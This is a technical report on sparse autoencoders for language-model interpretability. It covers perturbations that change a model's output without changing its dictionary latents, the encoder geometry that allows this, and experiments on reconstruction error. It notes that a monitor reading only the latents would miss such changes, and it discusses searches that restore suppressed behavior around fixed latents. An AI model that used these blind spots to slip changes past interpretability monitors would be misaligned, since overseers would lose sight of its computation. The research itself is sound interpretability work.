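# Perturbations that change a model's output but not its sparse dictionary latents

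## What a sparse dictionary records and what it leaves out

A sparse dictionary describes a neural network's internal state in terms that a person can read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs, build one by training a second, shallow network on the internal states of the first. The second network rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions selected from a long list that it has learned. The sum seldom matches the state exactly, and the original network computes with the difference as well as the sum. A change to the state can therefore alter the network's output while the selected directions stay the same. Researchers can use such perturbations to test how much of the network's computation those directions cover.

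### Activations and superposition

Most of the work concerns transformer language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer, the model holds one vector for each token, called an activation. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP sublayer, a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector already there, and later sublayers read from this running sum, called the residual stream (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. The residual stream after a given layer, taken at all token positions together, therefore determines everything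 the model computes afterward.

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature here is a property such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that superposition can occur in small artificial networks.

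Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Take two features, each either absent (0) or present (1), and store both in one number, h = f1 − f2. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is present, and −1 means that only the second is. A value of 0 means that either both are present or neither is, and h alone can't distinguish these cases. If each feature is present independently with probability p, both are present with probability p². For features that each appear in one input in a hundred, that is one input in ten thousand, so storing them in the same number rarely hides their presence. It is less certain that large trained models are organized this way, but sparse dictionaries rest on the assumption that they roughly are.

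### The sparse autoencoder

The standard dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that tries to undo the packing. It has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x,

z = s(W_enc x + b_enc)

x_hat = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x has n entries and z has many more, one for each latent. The encoder computes a latent's pre-activation by taking the dot product of x with the latent's encoder direction (a row of W_enc) and adding a bias. The function s then sets most of the pre-activations to zero, which gives the sparse code z. The latents with values above zero form the active set. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by its decoder direction (a column of W_dec) and adds the results to a constant vector to get the reconstruction, x_hat. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, the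 two start training identical and can then diverge.

A sparse dictionary contains many latents, but only a few are active on each token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, at target sparsity levels of 80 and 160 active latents per token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

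Three choices of s are common:

- ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero and keeps the rest.
- JumpReLU sets everything up to a positive threshold to zero and leaves larger values as they are. Each latent learns its own threshold.
- TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations for each activation and sets the others to zero.

Suppose four latents have pre-activations of 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5. ReLU keeps the first three, JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 keeps the first two, and TopK with k = 1 keeps only the first. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that a latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive even when the feature it tracks is absent, so ReLU lets through false positives. Lowering the bias removes them, but it also shrinks the latent's value when the feature is present. A threshold sets the weak values to zero and leaves the strong ones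 unchanged.

Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x_hat. ReLU SAEs add a penalty on the sum of the latent values, and JumpReLU SAEs add one on the number of active latents. TopK SAEs need no penalty, because k already limits the count. Shu and colleagues note that without pressure toward sparsity, an SAE could simply memorize its training data and disentangle nothing. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that, for a given training method and dictionary size, making the code sparser typically makes the reconstruction worse, so a list of active latents short enough to read comes with some reconstruction error.

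Lieberum and colleagues chose the word "latent" to distinguish the directions a dictionary learns from the features the language model is supposed to contain. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that one feature may be split across several latents or absorbed into a more specific one. So even a perfect reconstruction would not guarantee that the dictionary had found the model's own features. The main concern here is a separate problem, which is what the latents fail to capture at all.

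### The remainder

The reconstruction error e is whatever the reconstruction misses:

x = x_hat + e

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report that the error is 1 to 15 percent of the variance of the activations for their SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small research model. This percentage, or its complement, variance explained, is usually the main measure of a dictionary's quality. As He and colleagues say of their own scores, variance explained does not account for how the errors affect the model's later computation. A component's effect downstream may be much larger or smaller than its share of the variance suggests.

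The original model computes from the activation x, which includes the reconstruction error e. An interpreter usually looks only at which latents in z are active, how strongly, and what labels people have given them. The interpreter's account therefore omits anything e contributes to the output, however good the labels are.

An experimenter can see the effect of the omission by splicing, which means replacing x with x_hat at the layer in question and letting the model's run continue. Lieberum and colleagues report the resulting rise in next-token prediction loss as their main measure of fidelity. When Gao and colleagues spliced their 16-million-latent dictionary into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

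To study latents inside an otherwise intact model, researchers add the error e back after decoding. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes e on the original input and holds it constant, so the model with its SAEs in place gives the same outputs as before. The outputs must match because x_hat + e = x, so the match is no evidence that the latents cover the computation. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the error as part of the model's computation and give it its own unlabeled nodes in their graphs of latents.

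Much of this also applies to transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a sublayer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. SAEs and transcoders are both in current use. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Google's Gemma Scope 2 as combining them for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Two opposite failures

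A code can fail to track the computation it describes in two ways. One is that the latents change while the output stays the same. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) looked for failures close to this in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They searched for single-token edits to a prompt that would move the SAE's latents as far as possible, or toward those of an unrelated prompt. In most of their scenarios, such edits could manipulate the latents without notably affecting the language model's own activations, so someone interpreting the latents would read a different description of nearly the same state.

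The rest of this report covers the second failure, in which the model's output changes while the latents stay the same. Someone interpreting the latents sees the same description as before, even though the model now behaves differently, and a monitor that watches only the latents misses the change.

Evidence that an encoder is oversensitive is not evidence that it misses information the model uses, or vice versa. An oversensitive encoder has latents that switch on or off in response to differences that don't affect the model's output, but it can still register everything the model uses. An encoder with perfectly stable latents can still miss a direction on which the output depends.

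### What "unchanged" can mean

Claims that the latents "stayed the same" vary considerably in strength. For example, a code might have four latents, A to D, with values 2.0, 0, 0.7 and 0.

The weakest experiments fix only a chosen subset of the latents. For example, A must stay at 2.0 while the other three may take any value. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) use this version. They set selected latents to chosen values to suppress a behavior, then search for changes to the residual stream that restore the behavior while those latents stay close to their set values. They distinguish a causal handle, a set of latents that changes the behavior when someone intervenes on it, from a complete bottleneck, a set that leaves no other way to restore the behavior once it is controlled. A successful search shows that the set is not a complete bottleneck. It does not by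 itself show that the dictionary missed anything, because latents outside the set may have restored the behavior.

An experiment can instead fix the active set, so that A and C stay on and B and D stay off, but C may rise from 0.7 to 7. Measures that count the latents two states share can also miss such changes in activation strength. Li and colleagues, for example, score two inputs by the overlap between their k most active latents. Two states can get a perfect score and still have quite different reconstructions.

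The strictest condition fixes every latent value. Write x' for the perturbed activation, with x_hat' and e' for its reconstruction and error. Then

x' − x = (x_hat' − x_hat) + (e' − e)

The decoder sees only z, so equal codes give equal reconstructions and the first bracket is zero. The whole perturbation lies in the error. Only under this condition does a changed output point to the remainder without further analysis. (Why an encoder returns the same code for different activations is a matter of geometry, taken up in the next section.)

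Fixing every latent's value also fixes the active set and the values of any subset of latents. Neither of these two looser conditions implies the other. If only latent A is held at 2.0, latent B may switch on, and if only the active set is held, A's value may drift. Experimenters often accept a small drift, but the size of the tolerance matters because a slight change in an influential latent could itself change the output.

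It also matters where the change enters the model. In an activation-level perturbation, the experimenter writes a vector directly into the model's internal state, as Cui and colleagues do. In an input-level perturbation, the experimenter edits the text or image, and the model computes its own activations. Writing into the state gives precise control, and an optimizer can search for the exact vector, but the result may be a state that no real input would produce. Editing the input avoids this problem, and Li and colleagues add that it is the more realistic threat, since an attacker can change a prompt far more easily than a model's internals. However, one edited token can alter activations at many positions and layers, so even if the codes at one position are equal, the difference in output may have come through another position.

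### Sufficiency

Let x now stand for the residual stream at all token positions after some layer, z(x) for the SAE's codes at those positions, and F for everything the model computes afterwards. The code is sufficient if, for any two states x and x',

z(x) = z(x') implies F(x) = F(x')

The code alone determines the model's output. But if the SAE is trained on the output of a single sublayer, the model's output also depends on the rest of the residual stream, which bypasses the dictionary.

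This is a more forgiving standard than a clean splice. If F(x_hat) equals F(x) for every state, the code is certainly sufficient. The reverse does not hold. Imagine that the error were itself a fixed function of the code, so that equal codes always came with equal errors. Splicing would still remove the error and could damage the output badly, yet anyone who knew z could in principle work out what the model would do. A poor splicing score is therefore a warning and falls short of a refutation. (Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues that goes by the same name, "sufficiency", but asks whether the reconstruction preserves the model's behavior on a task. That is a splicing test.)

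The claim that states with equal codes produce equal outputs may cover every vector that could be written into the residual stream, or only states that arise from real inputs. An activation-level perturbation can refute the broader claim without refuting the narrower one. A single pair of states with equal codes and different outputs refutes either version if both states fall within its range.

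## Why equal codes can hide different activations

In an SAE that is sparse enough to read, two different activations can share the same code. This depends only on the encoder, so anyone with the SAE's weights can check it without running the language model. It is harder to determine how far an activation can move before its code changes, and whether real inputs ever produce moves that leave the code unchanged.

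### Which changes leave the code alone

Write w_i for the encoder direction of latent i, b_i for its bias and θ_i for its threshold (zero in a ReLU SAE). The latent's pre-activation is p_i(x) = w_i · x + b_i. Adding a vector d to the activation changes it to

p_i(x + d) = p_i(x) + w_i · d

An active latent outputs its pre-activation, so its value stays the same only if w_i · d is zero. An inactive latent outputs zero as long as its pre-activation stays at or below the threshold. The vector d therefore preserves the code exactly when

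1. w_i · d = 0 for every active latent i, and
2. w_j · d ≤ θ_j − p_j(x) for every inactive latent j.

The right-hand side of condition 2 is the latent's slack, which is how much its pre-activation can rise before the latent switches on. The pre-activation can fall by any amount.

Since the reconstruction stays the same, the error goes from e to e + d, and splicing would remove the change.

A search can enforce condition 1 directly. Cui and colleagues enforce it for the latents they hold fixed by removing any component along those latents' encoder directions from each search step.

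If two activations have the same code, every activation on the straight line between them has it too. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders are all affine (linear plus a constant) once the active set is fixed, and that each active set corresponds to one region of activation space. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that linear inequalities define these regions, so each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Fixing the values of the active latents as well restricts the region to a flat slice, which is also convex. An experimenter who finds two activations with the same code can therefore move gradually from one to the other and measure how the output changes while the code stays the same.

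The activation function determines how abruptly the code changes at the edge of the slice. A ReLU latent that crosses its threshold rises continuously from zero, so a slight crossing barely changes the code and would count as no change under a criterion that allows small differences. A JumpReLU latent instead jumps from zero to its threshold value.

TopK has no fixed thresholds. An inactive latent stays off as long as its pre-activation is below that of the weakest active latent, so condition 2 becomes

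w_j · d < m(x) − p_j(x)

where m(x) is the k-th largest pre-activation. Every latent on a given token faces the same cutoff, but the cutoff moves from token to token. When k latents are strongly active, a TopK encoder can leave out another latent whose pre-activation is well above zero, and a large change along that latent's direction can go unrecorded. Once a change does cross the cutoff, it alters the code in two places. As *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points out, a new latent can switch on in a TopK SAE only by forcing another one off.

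The TopK conditions are much looser if an experiment fixes only which latents are active, not their values. For example, raising every pre-activation by the same amount preserves their order, so the same latents stay active.

### Counting the directions

Gemma 2 2B has activations of 2,304 dimensions (Balogh, *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Suppose that 70 latents are active, slightly fewer than the 80 that He and colleagues target in their sparser SAEs. Condition 1 puts 70 linear equations on the 2,304 entries of d. The solutions form a space of at least 2,304 − 70 = 2,234 dimensions, and more if some of the 70 encoder directions are combinations of the others. If every inactive latent has some slack, the activation can move at least a short way along any solution without changing the code, so the solutions are unencoded directions.

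Widening the dictionary does not by itself guarantee that different activations get different codes. The same question arises for ReLU layers in general, where a layer is called injective if different inputs always give different outputs. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proves that a layer without biases is injective if and only if, at every input, the rows of the weight matrix that have a non-negative dot product with that input (essentially the active rows) span the whole input space. The narrowest injective layers have two outputs per input dimension. For example, a layer can output ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and subtracting the second from the first recovers x.

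Layers with random weights need to be wider to be injective. Xie (2026), in *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, proves that a large random layer without biases is almost certainly injective above a sharp threshold in the number of outputs per input dimension, and almost certainly not below it. The threshold is between 4 and 7, and numerical estimates put it near 6.7.

The Gemma Scope SAEs in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have 16,384 latents per layer, 7.1 times the 2,304 input dimensions. A random layer of that shape would be wide enough to be injective, with about half of its outputs, some 8,000, active on a typical input. The SAE has only 70 active. Injectivity requires at least 2,304 active outputs at every input because, as Xie explains, with fewer there is always a direction in which nearby inputs can differ without changing the output. This part of the argument also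 holds with biases and thresholds. The collisions come from sparsity, so adding latents while keeping 70 active can't remove them.

Extra latents can limit how far the activation moves before the code changes. This example has 16,314 inactive latents, each with its own slack. They outnumber the free dimensions by seven to one, so every unencoded direction probably reaches some latent's threshold eventually, though this isn't guaranteed.

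### Why existence alone shows little

Let g be the gradient with respect to x of some output, such as a logit difference (the model's score for one next token minus its score for another). A small change d moves the output by about g · d. Among changes of a given length that satisfy condition 1, the one with the largest effect points along the part of g that lies in the 2,234 free dimensions.

If g pointed in a random direction, that part would contain on average 2,234/2,304, or 97 percent, of g's squared length. Its length would be the square root of that, about 98 percent of the length of g. Preserving the code would therefore reduce the largest possible effect of a change of a given size by less than 2 percent. The active encoder directions would have to span 1,728 dimensions for the reduction to reach half.

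Sparsity is the only property of the SAE that this calculation uses. An encoder with random weights and 70 active latents would give the same number. Finding a latent-preserving perturbation that has some effect on the output is therefore almost no evidence about the quality of a particular dictionary. Real gradients are not random, and in a good dictionary the active encoder directions should align with the directions the model uses. A measured share well below 98 percent would be evidence that the dictionary is good, while a share close to 98 percent would mean that, for this output, the active latents capture those directions no better than chance.

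The size of the perturbation also matters. If the activation moves along a unit vector u that satisfies condition 1, the longest step that preserves the code is

t_max = the smallest value of slack_j / (w_j · u), over inactive latents with w_j · u > 0

For a rough sense of scale, suppose that the inactive latents have random encoder directions of length 1 and all have the same slack s. A step of length 1 in a random direction changes a typical pre-activation by about 1/48 (48 is the square root of 2,304) and raises the most affected of the 16,314 pre-activations by about 4/48. The activation can therefore move about 12 times s in a random direction before any latent switches on, but only s along an inactive latent's encoder direction. Trained encoders don't have random directions or equal slacks, and a single latent close to its threshold can sharply reduce the distance, so the distance for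 a real SAE has to be measured.

### A worked example

In a small example, the activation has three entries and a JumpReLU SAE has four latents. The encoder directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), so the third and fourth latents respond to positive and negative values of the third entry. Each latent's decoder direction equals its encoder direction, there are no biases, and every threshold is 0.5. The rest of the model is a single readout vector, (1, −1, −4). Its dot product with the activation is the logit difference between answer A and answer B, and the model picks A when the difference is positive.

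For x = (2, 1, 0), the code is (2, 1, 0, 0). The reconstruction equals x, so the error is zero. The logit difference is 2 − 1 = 1, so the model outputs A.

Adding d = (0, 0, 0.4) raises the third latent's pre-activation to 0.4, which is below its threshold, and lowers the fourth's to −0.4. The code is still (2, 1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is still (2, 1, 0), but the logit difference is now 2 − 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the model picks B. The spliced model computes from the reconstruction, so its logit difference stays at 1. The SAE had reconstructed x perfectly, so a measure of reconstruction quality at x would not have predicted this change.

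More generally, adding (0, 0, t) makes the logit difference 1 − 4t, which turns negative once t passes 0.25. The range of t that flips the answer while leaving the code unchanged depends on the dictionary:

| Dictionary | Code at (2, 1, 0.4) | Spliced logit difference at (2, 1, 0.4) | Hidden changes that flip the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at 0.5 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.25 < t ≤ 0.5 |
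| Thresholds at 0.3 | (2, 1, 0.4, 0) | −0.6 | 0.25 < t ≤ 0.3 |
| Third and fourth latents deleted | (2, 1) | 1 | every t above 0.25 |
| TopK with k = 2 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.25 < t < 1 |

With thresholds at 0.3, the third latent switches on and the spliced model matches the full model's logit difference of −0.6. A narrow range of perturbations still flips the answer without switching the latent on, and only a threshold of 0.25 or less would eliminate it. That threshold would be low enough only for this activation. If the model had started closer to undecided, with a logit difference of 0.1, a t of 0.03 would flip the answer.

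Deleting the third and fourth latents leaves no threshold to limit the change. At t = 10, the logit difference is −39 and the code is still the same. If only the fourth latent were deleted, the third latent's threshold would still limit how far t could increase, but t could decrease without limit.

A change in activations can leave the code unchanged for two reasons. The first is that the dictionary has a suitable latent, but the change is too weak to push it over its threshold. This effect is limited in size, and lowering the threshold shrinks it but lets in more of the false positives that JumpReLU thresholds are meant to suppress. The second is that the dictionary has no latent for the direction of the change. Adjusting thresholds can't fix this, so the dictionary would need a new latent.

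The two cases also differ in where the direction is hidden. With all four latents present, the third direction is hidden near (2, 1, 0) but not near (2, 1, 1), where the third latent is active and any movement along the direction changes that latent's value. With the two latents deleted, the direction is hidden everywhere. Balogh draws the same distinction between a pointwise collision, in which two particular inputs get the same code, and a transformation that leaves the code unchanged over the whole domain.

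In a trained SAE, the second case is probably a matter of degree. If the 16,384 encoder directions span all 2,304 dimensions, no direction is orthogonal to all of them, so none is hidden everywhere. But a direction may have no well-aligned latent. The activation can then move far along that direction before any latent switches on, and that latent's label may describe something else.

### The encoder gap

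An older theory deals with the same slack and treats it as a virtue. In sparse coding, which predates SAEs, the encoder solves an optimization problem for each input instead of doing one pass through a network. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, study classifiers that take such a code as their input. The encoder picks the code z that minimizes

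½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of D are the dictionary directions, called atoms, each scaled to length 1. The last term is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z, so a larger λ gives a sparser code. At the minimum, the dot product of the remainder x − Dz with each atom has absolute value exactly λ if the atom is active and at most λ if it is inactive.

The encoder gap measures how far the inactive atoms are below that limit. It is the (s+1)-th smallest value of λ − |D_i · (x − Dz)| across all atoms i, where s is a chosen number at least as large as the number of active atoms. If the gap is large, all but s of the atoms are far from switching on.

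Suppose an attacker adds a vector of length at most ν to the input. Both the added vector and the resulting shift in the reconstruction can change the remainder. Sulam and colleagues show that this shift also has length at most ν, so an atom's dot product with the remainder can grow by at most 2ν. If the gap exceeds 2ν, all the atoms it covers stay inactive. The code moves by at most ν/√(1 − η), where η measures how far any s atoms are from being mutually orthogonal. This guarantee is a little weaker than equal codes, because the values of active atoms can change and one of them could drop to zero.

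Sulam and colleagues use this result to certify that the label predicted by a classifier that takes the code as input can't change as long as ν is at most half the gap and also small relative to the classifier's margin, the top class's lead over the others. Since the gap can't exceed λ, the certified radius can't exceed λ/2. In their experiments on handwritten digits, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3 allowed larger certified radii but made the representation cruder.

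Unlike a code-based classifier, a language model with an SAE attached computes from x, and only the interpreter reads the code. The inequality that keeps a code-based classifier stable therefore describes changes to x that reach the model but barely affect the code. A larger gap means a larger set of such changes.

The worked example behaves this way under sparse coding too. With λ = 0.5 and the three axes as atoms, the code for (2, 1, 0) is (1.5, 0.5, 0), the remainder is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the gap for s = 2 is 0.5. The guarantee covers changes shorter than 0.25, but some larger changes also leave the code unchanged. Adding (0, 0, 0.4) does so because the remainder's dot product with the third atom rises only to 0.4, which is below λ.

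The theorems do not carry over directly to SAEs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that an SAE encoder replaces the optimization with a single forward pass and may return a worse code. In sparse coding, an atom's coefficient depends on whether the atom matches what the other atoms leave unexplained, while an SAE latent depends on x through one dot product, regardless of the other latents.

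When dictionary directions overlap, an SAE latent can miss information about its own feature. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) considers binary latents that are independently on or off and add their directions to a noisy activation. The best estimate of whether a latent is on then depends on evidence about the latents that overlap with it. A unit that computes a function of w · x + b ignores part of that evidence, because its output stays the same when x moves orthogonally to w. The paper proves that, for two overlapping directions that are not parallel, no such unit can give the correct probability at every input.

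### The same failure in image classifiers

Research on adversarial examples has mostly studied inputs that change a classifier's decision although a person would see no difference. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define the reverse case, which they call an invariance-based adversarial example. This is an input x* that gives the same result as x at some stage of a network (a layer, the logits or the final decision), although an oracle, usually a person, would put it in a different class.

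A pair of activations with equal codes and different outputs fits this definition closely. The SAE encoder takes the place of the network, and the language model's later layers take the place of the oracle. This version needs no human judge because the experimenter can measure directly whether the output changed.

To build their examples, Jacobsen and colleagues trained an invertible image classifier, meaning that the input image can be computed exactly from the final representation. They split that representation into the logits, which determine the class, and the remaining "nuisance" variables, which don't affect the class. Then they combined the logits of one image with the nuisance variables of another and ran the network backward. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. This worked on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a standard collection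 of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 percent, similar to those of ordinary networks. A gradient-based search found nearly the same effect in a standard, non-invertible network.

The split resembles x = x_hat + e. The two parts together preserve all the information, but either one alone can leave out a great deal. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training objective, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for representing the rest. An SAE's objective has a similar gap. It rewards reconstruction, and omitting a low-variance direction adds little to the reconstruction loss, even if the model depends strongly on that direction.

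A follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), shows that this failure is separate from oversensitivity and that reducing one can worsen the other. A linear map's sensitivity depends on its largest singular value, which is the most that it stretches any direction. Its invariance depends on its smallest singular value and its null space (the directions it sends to zero), which the largest singular value does not determine.

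The paper gives the example of a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white, with a cutoff at 0.5. The classifier is very robust to small changes because most of them don't push a pixel across the cutoff. But two images that a person reads as a one and a four can become identical after rounding. The same trade-off should apply to an SAE, because raising the thresholds to keep latents from firing on irrelevant differences also makes them miss more relevant ones.

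Another of the paper's examples corresponds to the deleted latents. The task is to tell whether a point lies on the smaller or the larger of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, and the classifier computes the point's length from only 490 of its coordinates. It still scores nearly 100 percent on test data, because random test points almost never have enough of their length in the other ten coordinates to cause an error. But an attacker can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only those ten coordinates, which leaves the classifier's decision unchanged.

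### What the geometry leaves open

The sphere classifier would be harmless if nobody ever produced the unusual points, and the same holds for an SAE. Puthawala and colleagues note that a layer that isn't injective over the whole space can still be injective on a restricted set of inputs. For example, a layer that applies ReLU to each coordinate merges many inputs but keeps all inputs with positive coordinates distinct. Real activations may likewise occupy a small part of activation space, and the code could be enough to tell them apart there even though every point has thousands of unencoded directions around it.

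In the worked example, deleting the last two latents loses no information if the activation's third entry is zero on every real input, or if it always equals the first entry minus twice the second, because the code then determines it. Information is lost only if real inputs produce two activations that agree in the first two entries and differ in the third. Whether this happens depends on the language model and its inputs, so it cannot be determined from the encoder's weights.

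Balogh offers some evidence that real text comes close to these directions. The study makes controlled edits to sentences, such as adding a negation or swapping a number, and measures how far the code moves relative to its original length. It also tests whether a probe, a simple classifier trained on internal states, can detect negation in sentence templates absent from its training data. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random negated sentence above a random one without negation, so 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is chance. The probe scored 1.00 on the activations of Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.85 on the codes of a standard SAE. When Balogh retrained the SAE with a penalty on uneven responses to such edits, the score rose to 0.91, so at least part of the loss came from how the standard SAE had arranged its latents.

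These SAEs were small, with 4,096 latents. The result concerns information that gets weaker in the code, not pairs of inputs with equal codes. A probe's success also doesn't show that the language model itself uses the lost information. But Balogh reports that standard alternatives, including JumpReLU, barely changed the weakest responses, which suggests that the usual training objectives do little to prevent the problem.

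## Experiments that remove or replace the reconstruction error

To learn whether the language model uses what an SAE leaves out, an experimenter has to change the reconstruction error and measure the output. The simplest method is splicing, which removes the error. But almost any change of that size might do some damage, so the experimenter also needs to know how much damage to expect.

### Gurnee's comparison with random points

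*SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (Gurnee, March 2024) compared each reconstruction x_hat with a random point at the same distance ε from the original activation x. Gurnee ran the model once with x_hat in place of x and once with the random point.

The measure of damage was the KL divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities and the new ones. This is the average of log(P/Q) over all possible next tokens, weighted by P, where P is a token's original probability and Q is its new one. It is zero only if the probabilities have not changed.

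The experiment used GPT-2 small, which has 768-dimensional activations, and SAEs with 32 latents per dimension. Gurnee substituted activations at one layer at a time, over 2 million tokens. Depending on the layer, the SAE reconstructions changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. They also raised prediction loss 2 to 4 times as much.

These SAEs had a known defect called shrinkage, in which the penalty on latent values makes them too small, so x_hat is shorter than x. Gurnee rescaled the original activation to the length of x_hat, and the output hardly changed. Rescaling x_hat to the length of x made the damage to the output slightly worse. The damage therefore came from the reconstruction's direction, not its length.

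When Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, the SAE reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of a random point on that token's prediction. This suggests that the difference does not arise only because SAE errors at neighboring tokens might point the same way and add up, while random errors tend to cancel. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the reconstruction had 0.9 to 1.7 times the random effect.

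The damage also varied widely from token to token. Gurnee drew 500 random points for each token tested at layer 6 and found that many reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random point, while many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap between reconstruction damage and random damage at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too. Rare tokens were no worse than common ones.

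Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing the distance between x and x_hat might not make the reconstruction more faithful to the model. But Gurnee also listed reasons for doubt, the first being that random points might be a bad comparison.

### A fairer random baseline

A random direction in 768 dimensions points mostly where real activations rarely vary, and the model's output may be insensitive to changes in much of that space. The 2026 paper *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* uses a standard approximation in which the KL divergence for a small error e is about ½ eᵀGe, where the matrix G measures how strongly the output responds to each direction. Two errors of equal length can therefore have very different effects.

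Suppose the model responds equally to a fraction f of its dimensions and ignores the rest. A random error has on average only a fraction f of its squared length in the dimensions that matter, so an error of the same length that lies wholly within them causes a KL divergence 1/f times as large. A ratio of 2.2 corresponds to f = 0.45, and a ratio of 4.5 to f = 0.22. If GPT-2 small used between about 170 and 350 of its 768 dimensions, SAE errors could produce Gurnee's whole range of ratios even if they were random within those dimensions.

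As a partial remedy, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, drew random activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, then moved the original activation x toward a random one. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) points out that the direction from x to a target t is t − x, so a step along it also removes part of x. Removing part of x is especially damaging, and an SAE error need not do it.

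Their own baseline draws two matched random activations, t1 and t2, and moves x along t1 − t2. This difference follows the covariance of real activations but has no built-in component along −x. A second version uses the difference between two real activations. If activations are roughly sums of features, this difference mixes feature directions, some with negative signs.

Lee and Heimersheim then reran Gurnee's test on GPT-2 small. They confirmed that reconstructions do much more damage than random points in unmatched directions. Both new baselines generally did about as much damage on average as the reconstructions, and at layer 6 the match was nearly exact for SAEs of several sparsity levels. The results varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of the linear and nonlinear parts of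 the error, reports that the effect disappears, which is a little stronger than the layer-by-layer results support.

SAE errors no longer look pathological against the new baseline, but they still damage the model's output. An SAE that discarded only information the model doesn't use would do less damage than the matched baseline. By this measure, the errors of ordinary SAEs do about as much damage as the baseline, which is a random mixture of the directions in which activations normally vary.

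The better baseline also weakened an earlier result. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that moving toward another real activation changed the output sooner than moving toward a matched random one, and took this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to feature directions. After removing −x from the comparison, Lee and Heimersheim found little difference between the two, and Heimersheim lowered the stated confidence in the result in a note added to the original post.

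Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations along the decoder directions of latents that were inactive in the text. These directions always changed the output more than unmatched random ones. Whether they had a larger effect than the matched baseline depended on the SAE's type and sparsity, and SAEs with fewer active latents had more influential directions. So the SAEs had learned directions that matter for the model's output, even though their errors mattered too.

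### Activation plateaus

The effect of an error depends on its size as well as its direction. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the error vector without changing its direction, the KL divergence stayed almost flat at first and then rose roughly linearly.

Heimersheim and Mendel rotated real GPT-2 small activations toward random ones while keeping their length constant, and the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat region an activation plateau. When they started from a random activation instead, the output began to change immediately.

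They propose error correction as the explanation. In superposition, each active feature produces a weak false signal along the feature directions that overlap with its own. A network that computes with such features needs to suppress signals below a threshold and respond only to stronger ones. A random perturbation spreads a little noise over many features and stays below most of their thresholds, whereas a smaller perturbation can cross them if it is concentrated along a few feature directions.

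KL divergence exaggerates the plateau somewhat. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that it starts flat even when they perturb the activation just before the model turns it into logits, where no later layer could correct the perturbation. They therefore measured the distance between final-layer activations instead. This distance rises gently at first, but a sharp rise still follows.

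Later layers produce much of the effect. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) interpolated between GPT-2 Large's activations on two prompts that differed only in their last token. The plateaus became flatter and the boundary between them sharper with each successive layer. Holding the MLP outputs constant eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference.

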